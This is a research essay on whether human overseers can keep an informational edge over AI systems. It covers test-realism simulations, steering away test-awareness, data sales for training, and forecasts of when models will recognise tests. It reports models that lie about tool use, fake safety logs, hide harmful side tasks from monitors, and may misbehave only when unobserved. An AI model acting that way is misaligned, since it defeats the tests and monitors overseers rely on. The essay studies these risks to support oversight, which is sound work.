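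Predicting actual rates was harder. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat the assumption that nothing would change on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many rates hardly changed, which makes that assumption difficult to beat. Rates did change by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was better on eight of those. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2.

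Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real computer environments. Such differences are a serious problem for agents, which may take hundreds of steps that depend on files and services outside the conversation. OpenAI uses another model to simulate the responses of the agent's tools, because running an unreleased agent on real systems would risk the harm that the test is supposed to predict. When this simulator had only basic information, a judge comparing simulated with real work mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator also had the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. However, the judge was based on GPT-5.4, and the agent under test was the newer GPT-5.5, which might detect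 differences that the judge missed.

The method also gives developers an advantage over outside evaluators, who don't have the conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Its forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour in chats were useful but rougher. Its errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Outside evaluators have much less suitable material for disguising a coding-agent test as real use than for disguising a chat test.

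### Why nobody can fully verify a test's realism

Some safety researchers doubt that any developer can show before release that a capable model cannot recognise its tests. Tests must be safe, so they limit the harm the model can do, while real use gives it at least some power to cause harm. A disloyal model only has to find a few opportunities that no tester could safely have created, so it does not need to classify every situation correctly.

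Developers might measure how well a model distinguishes tests from an imitation of real use, but a clever model could recognise that the imitation is also a test. Probes and a model's mentions of testing have the same weakness, because checking whether they indicate what the model will do in real use requires data from real use, which do not exist before release.

Deployment Simulation partly answers this objection by comparing its forecasts with what happens later. Those comparisons are good evidence about common misbehaviour in models that resemble earlier ones, but weak evidence about a new model that waits for a rare opportunity. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. Even a perfect copy of last month's traffic cannot contain this month's events, so a disloyal model could wait to misbehave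 until it read about something that happened after its release.

Brazilek and Ornament instead propose making real use look more like testing. Even a little doubt might restrain a disloyal model that treats everything as a test until it is sure that it isn't in one. But if OpenAI's agents do worse in tests because they misread what the tests are for, false signs of a test could make them worse at ordinary work too. The proposal is new, and Brazilek and Ornament are asking for comments on it.

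Developers combine methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing. Monitoring real use can reveal what tests miss, but only after the model has had a chance to do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described how the company had released a long-running model for limited internal use and seen failures that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access, built new tests from those failures, and then restored some access.

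Outside evaluators are also starting to get access that only developers used to have. Under an agreement announced in November, six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying models during training, testing and internal use. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a separate six-week review of how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception.

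### Reading and changing a model's internals

White-box access offers another way to learn what a model would do if it did not suspect a test. Anthropic tried this with Opus 4.6. Its researchers found a direction in the model's activations, as for a linear probe, by comparing prompts describing the assistant as being in a test with prompts describing it as talking with a user. They then suppressed that direction, a technique called steering, while auditing the model.

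The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved moderately more, mainly by cooperating with harmful requests from users and harmful instructions from the companies deploying it. It misbehaved more often than Opus 4.5 normally does, but less often than Sonnet 4.5 normally does. It still almost never misbehaved in scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research. Suppressing random directions had much less effect, so the change was probably not just a side effect of interfering with the model.

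The results may mean that Opus 4.6 would behave somewhat worse in real use than its audits suggest. But suspecting a test may also help the model recognise when someone is trying to misuse it. If so, steering removed a defence that the model would still have with real users, and the unsteered results better predict its behaviour in real use. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities, and the experiment cannot show which is right.

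Steering did not remove all signs of awareness either. Anthropic trained a copy of Opus 4.6 to translate the model's activations into ordinary text, then applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript of the blackmail scenario. This method found evaluation awareness in a very high share of transcripts. Suppressing the test direction reduced that share substantially, but it remained fairly high even though the model had almost stopped mentioning tests. The method may overstate awareness, because one suggestive translation is enough to count a transcript. If each translation had an independent 2% chance of wrongly indicating awareness, the method would flag 64% of transcripts that contained none. The scenario was also one of Anthropic's less realistic ones.

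Overseers should be able to keep this kind of advantage even as models gain better web search and access to more files, as long as the models cannot obtain their own activations that way. But overseers could lose it by using what they find to train the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that if developers penalise suspicious reasoning or activations, a model may learn to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

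If such a penalty halved the number of shortcuts that a model openly discussed, an overseer who counted only those would conclude that the penalty was working, even if the model took as many shortcuts as before and just mentioned half as many.

A model's reasoning can also become less revealing without such a penalty. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers told models to complete a harmful side task without attracting a monitor's attention. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. Because the models were told to be secretive, the drop shows a greater ability to conceal a plan, not a greater tendency to do so. During training, an error exposed Opus 4.6's written reasoning to the reward signal, but in fewer than 0.01% of episodes.

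The same uncertainty affects the apparent success of o3's later training. In a test that tempted the model to falsify safety logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or still reasons about its graders without writing it down. They are using the reasoning that models still write down to check new detection methods, and this checking will be much harder if models stop writing it.

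## Observation: how much of work and private life AI systems can read

Developers learn about their models partly by reading what the models write, and AI systems can learn about their overseers in the same way. An overseer's emails, calendar, chat messages and meeting transcripts may together contain most of what she knows about a decision. Whether a particular AI system learns this information depends on how much people record, how much of the record the system is allowed to open, and how much of it developers use for training.

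These quantities are easy to confuse. If Crane's phone had transcribed his customer's call, a record would exist, but an agent without access to the phone could not have read it. If the transcript had gone to his inbox and the agent could read his email, the agent could have found it, even though no developer had trained a model on it. And if a developer had bought his company's archive a year later, long after the deletion, a model might have learned from it how car-rental firms usually handle requests from lawyers.

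Suppose people record half of the facts that bear on an overseer's decisions, her agent is allowed to open half of those records, and it finds the relevant one 80% of the time when it has access. The agent then has 20% of the facts. Access to every record would raise this to 40%, and adding perfect search would raise it to 50%. The agent could exceed 50% only if people recorded more or if it inferred unrecorded facts. Nobody has measured these shares in a real workplace. The available figures are for amounts of text, sums of money and the terms of particular deals.

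### How much people record

Text is the easiest part to estimate. In *Will we run out of data?*, a study by the research group Epoch AI, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much text people have produced. The table gives their later figures, for 2024, in trillions of tokens.

| Text | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Common Crawl, the web archive behind most open training sets | 130 |
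| All web pages that search engines index | 510 |
| The whole web, including closed platforms such as Facebook | 3,100 |
| One year of messages on Meta's apps | about 260 |
| One year of email, not counting duplicates | 625 |

These numbers are rough. The estimate for the indexed web ranges from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, the message count dates from 2020, and the email figure assumes that one email in ten is unique and that each unique email has 50 words. Villalobos and colleagues give 165 trillion tokens for messages, but they seem to have multiplied by their ratio of 0.8 words per token instead of dividing, so the table uses the corrected figure. Even so, the text people write in private messages and email each year apparently amounts to more than a quarter of what the whole web had accumulated by 2024.

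The volume of speech is far larger. If we assume, as a plausible round number, that the world's 8 billion people speak an average of 10,000 words a day, they produce about 100 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a month of speech would contain as many tokens as the entire web. Most of it is of no use to anyone outside the conversation, but it includes Crane's phone call and most of the conversations in which colleagues explain what they really think.

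Software now transcribes some of this speech in meetings and medical visits. Doctors at the Permanente Medical Group in California used AI scribes, which draft a clinical note from the audio of a consultation, in more than 2.5 million visits between October 2023 and December 2024. These visits account for a tiny fraction of all speech. If people transcribed 1% of what they say, the transcripts would come to 365 trillion tokens a year, more than all the messages on Meta's apps.

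A conversation is recorded if even one participant records it. Suppose 5% of people, spread evenly through the population, wear a microphone or camera that is always on or bring a transcription tool to every conversation. Then about 10% of conversations between two people and 40% of meetings of ten would be recorded. Overseers should therefore expect to lose private knowledge from large meetings well before they lose it from conversations between two people.

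The defunct airline Spirit shows how much data a single company keeps. It stopped flying in May 2026, and Google then bid for its internal data. The first reports put this at about 100 million emails and 500 million messages on Microsoft Teams, a workplace chat program. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Commits Are for Sale* (2026), a court filing in November gave higher figures of 1.9 billion emails, 664 million Teams items and 91 million stored files. The email counts differ by a factor of 19, possibly because one includes copies of the same message in many inboxes. Estimates for whole economies deserve little confidence if even the parties to a sale have trouble counting one company's records.

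An airline's archive is also an uneven record of its work. It probably covers scheduling and budgets thoroughly, since people handle those at a desk. It would include what a flight attendant noticed about a nervous passenger, or what a mechanic told a pilot on the tarmac, only if somebody wrote it down afterwards.

### What an AI system may open

An agent can use only the records it has permission to read. Much of agents' current access dates from 2025. That April, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, and Anthropic let users connect Claude to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Docs. In August, Google gave its Gemini app a memory of earlier chats that was on by default. Microsoft's Recall, which frequently saves snapshots of the screen to the user's own computer, reached ordinary customers in April 2025 but stays off until the user turns it on. Microsoft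 had planned to turn it on by default but dropped the plan after security researchers objected.

Default settings matter because many people never change them. If memory is on by default, an assistant may have stored a year of notes about an overseer who has never thought about the setting.

An overseer's own settings only partly control how much of her work AI systems can read, because other people's agents can read what she sends them. If she keeps a plan from her own assistant but mentions it in an email, a colleague's assistant may still read it when summarising that email. WIRED's *The Age of the All-Access AI Agent Is Here* quotes a critic who objects that a system with access to a caller's contacts, emails and calendar is "accessing my data too". The article also quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal, who said in 2025 that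 the "total infiltration" of privacy by agents built into operating systems had not yet arrived, but that companies were pushing for it.

An AI system with permission to open a record may still lack the information in it. A manager with 100,000 emails of 50 words each has about 6 million tokens of mail, six times what fits in the context of current Claude models. Her agent therefore has to search, and it needs some idea of what to look for. An agent repairing a credential mismatch has no obvious reason to look for messages about lawyers. So even if Crane had described the call in an email, he might have been the only one to connect it with the deletion. Better agents may learn to check for such messages before doing anything irreversible, and larger contexts would also help.

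### One agent's day at work

A manager at a small hotel chain might use an AI agent that can open her email, calendar, shared files, browser and meeting transcripts. The agent needs her approval before spending money and saves notes for later. The case is invented, but none of these tasks would be unusual for a current agent.

| Time | What the agent does | What it learns about the manager |
|---|---|---|
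| 8:30 | Sorts the overnight email | She answers the owner first and leaves one supplier until last. She has a hospital appointment on Thursday. |
| 9:30 | Summarises a budget meeting from the transcript | She opposed a new booking system until the finance director offered to pay for training. |
| 11:00 | Drafts a reply to a supplier | She deletes the apology and changes "by Friday" to "soon". |
| 14:00 | Books her a train in the browser | Her home address, and that she will pay extra to avoid changing trains. |
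| 16:00 | Asks for sign-off on 12 refunds | She approves 11 within seconds and refuses the largest. |
| 17:30 | Saves its notes | Nothing new, but tomorrow it will still have the rest. |

By evening the agent has a lot of information about what she wants, including some things she has never put into words. She may not realize that she avoids promising dates, but the agent has edits that show it. It also has 12 examples of her refund decisions, and if most refunds are routine, it could probably predict her next approval without asking. Her sign-off on small refunds has become less valuable in a single afternoon, as a human's approval does over repeated requests in the off-switch game.

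The refusal is harder to interpret. She may object to refunds above a certain amount, she may distrust that guest, or the receptionist may have told her in the corridor that the guest had broken a lamp. The agent sees only the refusal, so it may wrongly learn that she rejects refunds above a certain amount. If she types a short explanation, the agent learns the right rule, but it then also has the private knowledge that made her refusal useful.

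The agent also misses anything that isn't recorded. If the owner phoned at lunch to say he intended to sell one of the hotels, she would decide differently about that hotel's contracts for the rest of the week. The agent's predictions about her would then be least accurate just after she had learned something new. It could notice the change and ask why, but it would still depend on her for the answer.

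Some employers hope to make reviewing the work of AI agents the main human job. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo from Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it. Employees in such a company would give most of their instructions and corrections to an AI system in writing. The work that people still did would therefore be among the best recorded, except for the reasons they kept to themselves.

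### What developers use for training

Developers want private records partly because they have already used much of the public text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that if trends continued, developers would train models on data sets about as large as the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Protege, a data broker, says AI laboratories have already taken everything on the internet and now want "real interaction between people", according to Financial News (2026). The value of Protege's transactions rose from $30 million in 2025 to at least $100 million in 2026.

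Failed companies were among the first to sell their internal data. heise online's *Lucrative internal data* describes a firm that had sold almost 100 sets of emails, Slack chats and source code from closed businesses, typically for $10,000 to $100,000 each. By October 2026, SimpleClosure, which helps start-ups wind down, had handled more than 150 such deals, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder, Keelan Miskell, received about $25,000 for a cryptocurrency start-up's code and expected perhaps $15,000 more for its files and messages.

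Healthy companies now get offers for their internal data too. Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026) summarises pitches that offered firms between $350,000 and $1.8 million for documents, emails, chats, support tickets and sometimes call transcripts. Google invited some Android developers to sell their apps' code. In Columbia Journalism Review's *An AI company wanted to buy my reporting notes*, a journalist recounts the company's approach. Individuals can set a price for their own data and sell it through a marketplace called Verb.

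The brokers claim in their pitches that laboratories spend more than $45 billion on private data, but this is a sales figure and should carry little weight. Protege's transactions, SimpleClosure's expected payments of about $10 million and Google's $10 million bid for Spirit's data add up to roughly $120 million, less than 0.3% of that amount. The true total is surely higher, because most deals are secret.

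#### What a model could learn from an airline

The Spirit sale is the largest publicly known of these deals, and it helps show what training on private records might do. Fortune (2026) reports that Google outbid the AI company Mercor, which had offered $7.5 million. By the first count of emails and messages, Google paid less than two cents for each. At Epoch AI's average lengths, they contain about 10 billion tokens, or 0.1% of the largest training sets of 2024. The later count of emails would raise that share to about 1%, excluding attachments and files.

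A model trained on so much other text would probably not retain what one dispatcher told another on a given afternoon, because most facts in an office archive appear in only one or two messages. Berglund and colleagues' models needed many paraphrases of a fact. Repeated training on the archive could make a model retain more, and larger models generally memorise more readily.

Such an archive more plausibly gives a developer examples of how people do office work, such as how a delay leads to a chain of messages, who needs to agree before a flight changes, and how a manager says no. Surge AI, another buyer, uses private records to build simulated workplaces where agents practise tasks, and scores the agents on their success. Nick Heiner, who leads this work, says one company's Slack history can be worth more than another's Slack, email and calendars together if its conversations are more varied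 and detailed. Such conversations could pass on some of the employees' tacit knowledge.

It is unclear whether training AI models on real work records helps. Newsroom America notes that no company has published a test comparing models trained on them with models trained on alternatives. High demand shows that buyers expect the data to help, but buyers of a new product with uncertain prices can easily be wrong.

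#### Recording employees as they work

Archives contain finished messages, but not the sentences people deleted or the menus they tried before finding the right one. In April 2026 Meta began collecting this kind of information from its own staff through its Model Capability Initiative. According to Roytburg (2026), who cites Reuters, the software recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on US employees' work computers, within a set list of applications and websites. Meta told staff that its models still lacked basic skills such as choosing from dropdown menus.

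Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and some worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, or help build their replacements. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that in June Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Later a Meta engineer found that the collected data were accessible across the company. The exposed tables held "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data", according to documents quoted in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta found no sign that employees had misused the data, but it suspended the programme and had not resumed it two months later.

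Meta has not said whether it ever trained a model on the data, so its models may have learned nothing from the programme. A report that a company is recording its staff for AI training is only weak evidence that any model has learned from the recordings.

Conversations with AI systems are another source, though people may not think of them as a record. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contained sensitive personal information. An overseer who asks a chatbot how to handle a difficult employee describes the problem in her own words and includes the background an outsider would need. Her description is often more informative than emails about the same problem, which leave out what their recipients already know.

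### What one agent knows and what every copy knows

When an agent reads an email, the contents don't pass to copies of the model working for other people. The agent may keep a note, but its owner can usually delete the note or withdraw access to the inbox. But if a developer trains the model on the email, whatever the model retains is in every copy, including those used by the overseer's competitors, and nobody can reliably remove it without retraining the model.

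Training is also too slow to give a model what a customer said this morning, but an agent with the right access could get that information within seconds.

Access and training therefore threaten different kinds of private knowledge. Facts about particular people and days, like Crane's phone call, are most at risk from access, because they go out of date too quickly and appear too rarely for training to capture them well. Skills and habits that many people share are more at risk from training, since a model can learn them from one airline's staff and use them at another. A safety team's unpublished test is at risk from both. An agent that reads the test in a shared folder could use it immediately, and if the file later became training data, every copy of the next model might recognise the test.

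An overseer can therefore lose her advantage over her own agent while keeping it over every other AI system. The hotel manager's agent may know her views on refunds very well, but an agent working for a guest does not. The advantage she keeps matters when she deals with other people's AI systems, for example when a supplier's agent negotiates with hers. It matters less for sign-off, because the agent that asks for her approval is usually the one that can read her email.

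Shared assistants lie between these cases. If a company gives one agent access to all its departments, the agent may have information that the manager lacks, such as what the finance director told the lawyers. She would then have less information about her own company than the agent, even if it had none about her private views. Companies can prevent this by limiting the agent to what each user is allowed to see. This protects colleagues from one another and, as a side effect, preserves some of the information each of them can contribute.

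A developer that keeps users' conversations may later train on them, making what a person told one copy of an AI system available to all copies. Whether this happens depends on the developer's terms and the user's settings, and either can change after the conversation.

### What limits recording, access and training

The Spirit sale is the best-documented test so far of whether legal and public pressure can stop a developer from getting private records. The flight attendants' union sued, arguing that employee data are "far more confidential" than customer data but get far less protection. The sale excluded passenger profiles from the start, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). In October, 121 members of Congress asked the two companies to halt the deal.

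Google then agreed to exclude health records, drug and alcohol tests, safety and disciplinary records and identity documents. It also accepted a stricter process for removing identifying details, with an independent assessor the union would help choose, and promised not to try to identify anyone. The union withdrew its objection, and a judge approved the sale on November 17 (Smalley, 2026, *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*). The opposition delayed the transfer by about three months and kept some of the most sensitive records out of it, but did not stop the transfer of the rest.

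The members of Congress wrote in their letter that "removing names, email addresses, or other direct identifiers" does not necessarily make data anonymous, according to *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026). The experiments in which agents identified people from ordinary prose support this concern. But even perfect anonymity would protect only the employees' privacy. A model can learn how a dispatcher solves a problem equally well from records that omit the dispatcher's name, so removing names does little to preserve people's informational advantage in how to do the work.

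Wilkins (2026), in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*, reports that a bill in Washington state would go further, prohibiting employers from selling workers' data for AI training even after removing names. Its sponsor, Mary Fosse, complains that employers can treat workers' messages "like scrap metal they can sell to AI labs". The bill has not passed. If it did, its effect would depend on whether companies kept the data in Washington or moved the business to another state.

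European law is already stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for using personal data and restricts new uses of data that an organisation collected for another purpose. The regulation may be one reason Meta limited its tracking to employees in the United States. Privacy law also helped keep patients' clinical histories from the X-ray system that Agarwal and colleagues tested. Software that reliably removes identifying details would weaken these limits on what AI systems can read, even if the law stayed the same.

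Legal privilege and secrecy rules keep some material out of AI systems' reach for longer. A client can generally refuse to disclose what she told her lawyer, but she may lose that right if she shares it with an outsider, so a careful lawyer has reason to keep an outside company's transcription tool out of the meeting. Governments keep classified material on separate networks, where a commercial assistant cannot open it. But they can also install a model on such a network, and the rules then limit only which copies of the model can read the material. There are no public figures on how much these rules reduce what AI systems read.

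Encryption has a similar limitation. Meta (2025) describes Private Processing, an optional feature that lets people use AI on their WhatsApp messages in a protected environment that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can look into. If it works as designed, the developer can't collect those messages for training. But the AI still has to read a message to summarise it, as does a model that runs entirely on someone's phone. These designs protect an overseer's private knowledge from the company that made her assistant, but the assistant itself still has full access to it.

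Refusals have had mixed results. At Meta, the petition won employees the right to pause for half an hour, but the company suspended the programme only after it later discovered the leak. It has since indicated that participation would be optional if the programme returned. That is a substantial concession, though workers who depend on an employer's goodwill may not feel free to decline. Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026) reports that Verb, a marketplace for people who volunteer to sell their data, excludes passwords, text messages and health data, and lets sellers refuse to deal with particular companies.

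People can also stop writing things down. A manager who knows that an agent reads her email may phone a colleague instead, and employees who expect their messages to train a replacement may explain less in them. This seems likely, but no study yet shows how often it happens. It would be hard to measure, because a conversation moved off the record looks the same in the data as one that never took place.

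If the habit spreads, it will distort the record as well as shrink it. People are most likely to move conversations about money, blame and personal conflict off the record, and these often explain their decisions. Agents would have plenty of evidence about what overseers approved but less and less about why. The hotel manager's agent would find 50 approved refunds and three refusals in its notes, but no explanation for the refusals, because the manager and the receptionist had agreed to discuss difficult guests only in person.

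## Forecasts: published predictions and what trends can support

A brief search found no published forecast of when overseers will lose their informational advantage over AI systems. But people have predicted several things that the timing depends on, such as how soon models would understand their own situation, how fast they would improve and how quickly organisations would adopt them. Some of these predictions are now old enough to check.

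### Early predictions of situational awareness

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) judged that GPT-3 had little situational awareness because it could not consistently predict text about its own architecture and training. But Cotra expected that for a model able to automate scientific research, being a machine-learning model would be as obvious as the fact that dropped objects fall. Cotra also expected such a model to understand its training and its trainers' psychology at least as well as the engineers who built it.

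Cotra was right about the basic facts, which models learned early. The claim about trainers looks too strong so far, since o3 and GPT-5 guessed poorly about their tests, though Cotra was describing a more capable system than either. Cotra also thought that developers could not hide every clue without making a model much less useful. Researchers have filtered out medical knowledge with little harm to performance in other subjects, but nobody seems to have tried filtering out knowledge of oversight in a leading model.

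Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, expected the most capable models to get better at applying their general knowledge of AI to themselves. A later version reports that GPT-4 answered 85% of an early set of questions about models' architecture and training. The paper also warned that a model with this skill might misbehave only where it expected not to get caught. Claude Fable 5.2 fits that description fairly well because it cheated less when told that a benchmark measured its behaviour, though the evidence is tentative.

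In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguished general knowledge of the world from "self-locating" information, such as which model one is and who is training it. Carlsmith was less sure that models would acquire the second kind, but expected it by default in AI assistants, because an assistant that answers email and books appointments has to know the date, the user and its own abilities. Today's agents do get this information as Carlsmith described. Carlsmith also thought that models might do some useful tasks without situational awareness. That may be true, but o3 wrote about alignment tests more often as it trained on difficult tasks unrelated to alignment, so models may develop situational awareness whether or not their tasks require it.

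None of these three works gave a date, so they can't be wrong about timing. In 2023, at least one researcher put the chance of human-level situational awareness by the end of 2025 above 50%. Measured by *AwarenessBench*, this was too early. Among models released up to 2025, the median model beat people on only one task, though that task was distinguishing tests from real use.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of AI development. By April 2027, its models are clever enough to guess that researchers may be setting traps for them, even though the developer has removed mentions of the idea from the training data. In March 2025, a month before the scenario came out, Apollo Research found Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognising alignment tests. If the scenario was meant to predict that such recognition would begin around April 2027, its date was about two years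 too late. Nobody can yet score the part about removing mentions from the training data.

By contrast, the scenario's numerical predictions were too fast on average. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of their qualitative predictions for 2025 were on pace, but that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they revised to about 75% in July 2026. Models therefore learned to recognise tests at a lower level of general ability than the scenario implied, and a forecast of general ability does not reliably predict evaluation awareness.

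### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

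Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI's agents solved one of these in September 2026, with a proof that a computer has checked. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

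Forecasts of how people would use AI were closer. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. According to Todd, most also correctly predicted no large effect on employment or GDP yet.

Todd's verdict does not fit every set of forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and models reached 82%. Lifland and Kokotajlo point out that forecasters overestimated progress on a coding benchmark, expecting 88% when the best score was 81%.

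Measurement also gets harder as models approach the top of a test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January prediction that by the end of the year, leading models would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, the estimated task length for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5. But the test contained so few long tasks that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Forecasts of when a score will get close to perfect are likely to have the same problem.

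In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Given the record of such forecasts, it may well happen earlier. This is a different event from overseers losing their informational advantage, because an AI system could outperform nearly all professionals and still not know about Crane's phone call, while a much weaker system that listened to his calls would.

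### How fast models improve and how fast organisations change

Forecasts that extrapolate trends from before late 2025 may already be too slow. METR, which evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after having staff work at Anthropic for 11 weeks. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the statistical estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

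*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times across different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

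Recognising a test is a well-specified task with a known answer, so models may be getting better at it faster than before.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their argument applies well to private records. Models can already read a company's email, but somebody has to connect them, decide what each one may open and deal with objections from lawyers and staff. Google needed about three extra months and several concessions to get Spirit's archive, and Meta had to suspend recording its own employees.

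However, organisations can change suddenly. When Google turned on its assistant's memory by default, one decision affected everyone who never looked at the setting. Access could therefore grow slowly for years and then jump, which a smooth trend would not predict.

### Projecting a trend in evaluation awareness

Li and colleagues provide the best data for a projection because they gave the same test to successive models from the same companies. A straight line fitted to AUROC would eventually exceed the maximum of 1, so converting each score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), works better. On this scale, going from 0.90 to 0.95 is nearly as large a step as going from 0.80 to 0.90. Todd recommends a similar adjustment, having learned too late that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

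OpenAI's three models have the most widely spaced release dates:

| Model | Released | AUROC | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.78 | 1.27 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.83 | 1.59 |

From first to last, the log-odds of the AUROC rose by 0.32 in 11 months, or 0.029 a month. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, which is 1.36 above GPT-5.4's value. At 0.029 a month, closing that gap would take 47 months, until early 2030. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to 4.60, and reaching it at the same rate would take 103 months, until late 2034.

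Other reasonable choices of data give very different dates:

| Scores used | Reaches 0.95 | Reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4 | early 2030 | late 2034 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | mid-2028 | early 2031 |
| The same two models on a smaller test set | late 2034 | late 2043 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2027 | mid-2028 |
| The same two models on a smaller test set | early 2039 | late 2054 |
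| Anthropic, Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | mid-2026 | early 2027 |
| The same two models, if half the gain came from size | late 2026 | late 2027 |
| Anthropic, Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6, picking the test from a pair | late 2026 | mid-2027 |

The smaller test set consists of the roughly 130 transcripts that Li and colleagues used to choose each model's questions. Google's two models scored 0.82 and 0.83 on these transcripts, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 on the full set. This difference alone makes the projected date for reaching 0.95 12 years later.

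Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model, so the gain from Haiku to Opus could come entirely from size, which would leave no trend over time to project. The last row uses a different measure, the UK AI Security Institute's results for picking a test out of a pair. The same models' unprompted mentions of tests became rarer, so a projection from those mentions would predict that models become steadily less aware of being tested.

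Two or three points are too few to forecast a date, even if everyone agrees on the measure. A line through two points always fits perfectly, so the fit can't be used to estimate the forecast's error. Small errors in the scores can also shift the date by years. With 746 transcripts, a score could easily be off by 0.015. If GPT-4.1's score is too low by that much and GPT-5.4's too high, OpenAI's models reach 0.95 in late 2036. If the errors are reversed, they reach it in mid-2028. The line also assumes a constant pace. If the pace doubled after GPT-5.4, as METR's estimate for Anthropic might suggest, the date moves from early 2030 to early 2028.

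A longer series would remove some of these problems, but not the most important one, which is that AUROC depends on the tests as much as on the model, and overseers choose the tests. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 imply an AUROC of about 0.97 for telling OpenAI's conventional scheming tests from real conversations, which is above the 0.95 threshold, but only about 0.50 for telling replayed conversations from real ones, which is no better than guessing.

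Even an AUROC of 0.99 would not mean that the overseer had lost its advantage. Under the assumptions of the earlier calculation, with one interaction in 100 a test, a model with that score that wrongly flagged 1% of real interactions as tests would catch 83% of tests, but only about 46% of its flags would be correct.

### Indicators instead of dates

A sounder method is to choose an indicator for each kind of private knowledge, decide in advance what result would show that the knowledge is no longer private, and measure the indicator for every new model.

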